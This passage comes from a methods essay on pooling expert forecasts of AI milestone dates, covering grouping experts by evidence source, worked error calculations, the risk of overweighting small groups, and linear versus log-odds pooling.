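A simpler option is to group the experts by their main source of evidence, pool the forecasts within each group, and then pool the resulting group forecasts. This needs less information than estimating the correlation between every pair of experts. It also makes the analyst's assumptions easy to see and criticize.

Suppose 12 experts rely on benchmark trends, 5 on historical base rates and 3 on how quickly companies adopt AI. Each expert's error is 10 years, and the errors have a correlation of 0.8 within groups and 0.2 between them. Weighting all experts equally gives a combined error of 6.9 years. Weighting the groups equally reduces it to 6.4 years, which matches the result from the best possible weights to one decimal place. If the grouping is meaningless and every pair of experts has a correlation of 0.5, weighting the groups equally raises the error from 7.2 to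 7.3 years, a smaller change than the reduction in the first case.

The main risk is giving too much weight to small groups. Suppose one of 20 experts uses a method no one else uses and has errors of 30 years, while the rest form groups of 12 and 7. With the same correlations, giving each group a third of the weight raises the combined error from 7.5 years to 12.2. An analyst should therefore limit the weight of very small groups or require some evidence that their method works. A dilution prior carries the same risk because it also gives more weight to unusual experts.

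LEAP already has written rationales from its panelists that an analyst could use to form the groups. Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of these rationales to describe the reasoning behind fast and slow forecasts. Two people could independently label each panelist's main source of evidence, and the analyst could check how much the combined date depends on whose labels she uses. If a panelist relies on several sources, she could split that panelist's weight across groups. Asking panelists directly would be more reliable than inferring their sources from the rationales.

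Averaging is reasonable within a group because the members share most of their evidence, but the choice of rule still matters between groups. Suppose the three groups give a milestone chances of 50%, 40% and 30% by 2035, and all started from 20%. A linear pool gives 40%. If each group has conditionally independent evidence, adding their updates in log odds gives 82%. But if the groups have seen the same facts and disagree about which facts matter, 40% is easier to defend.
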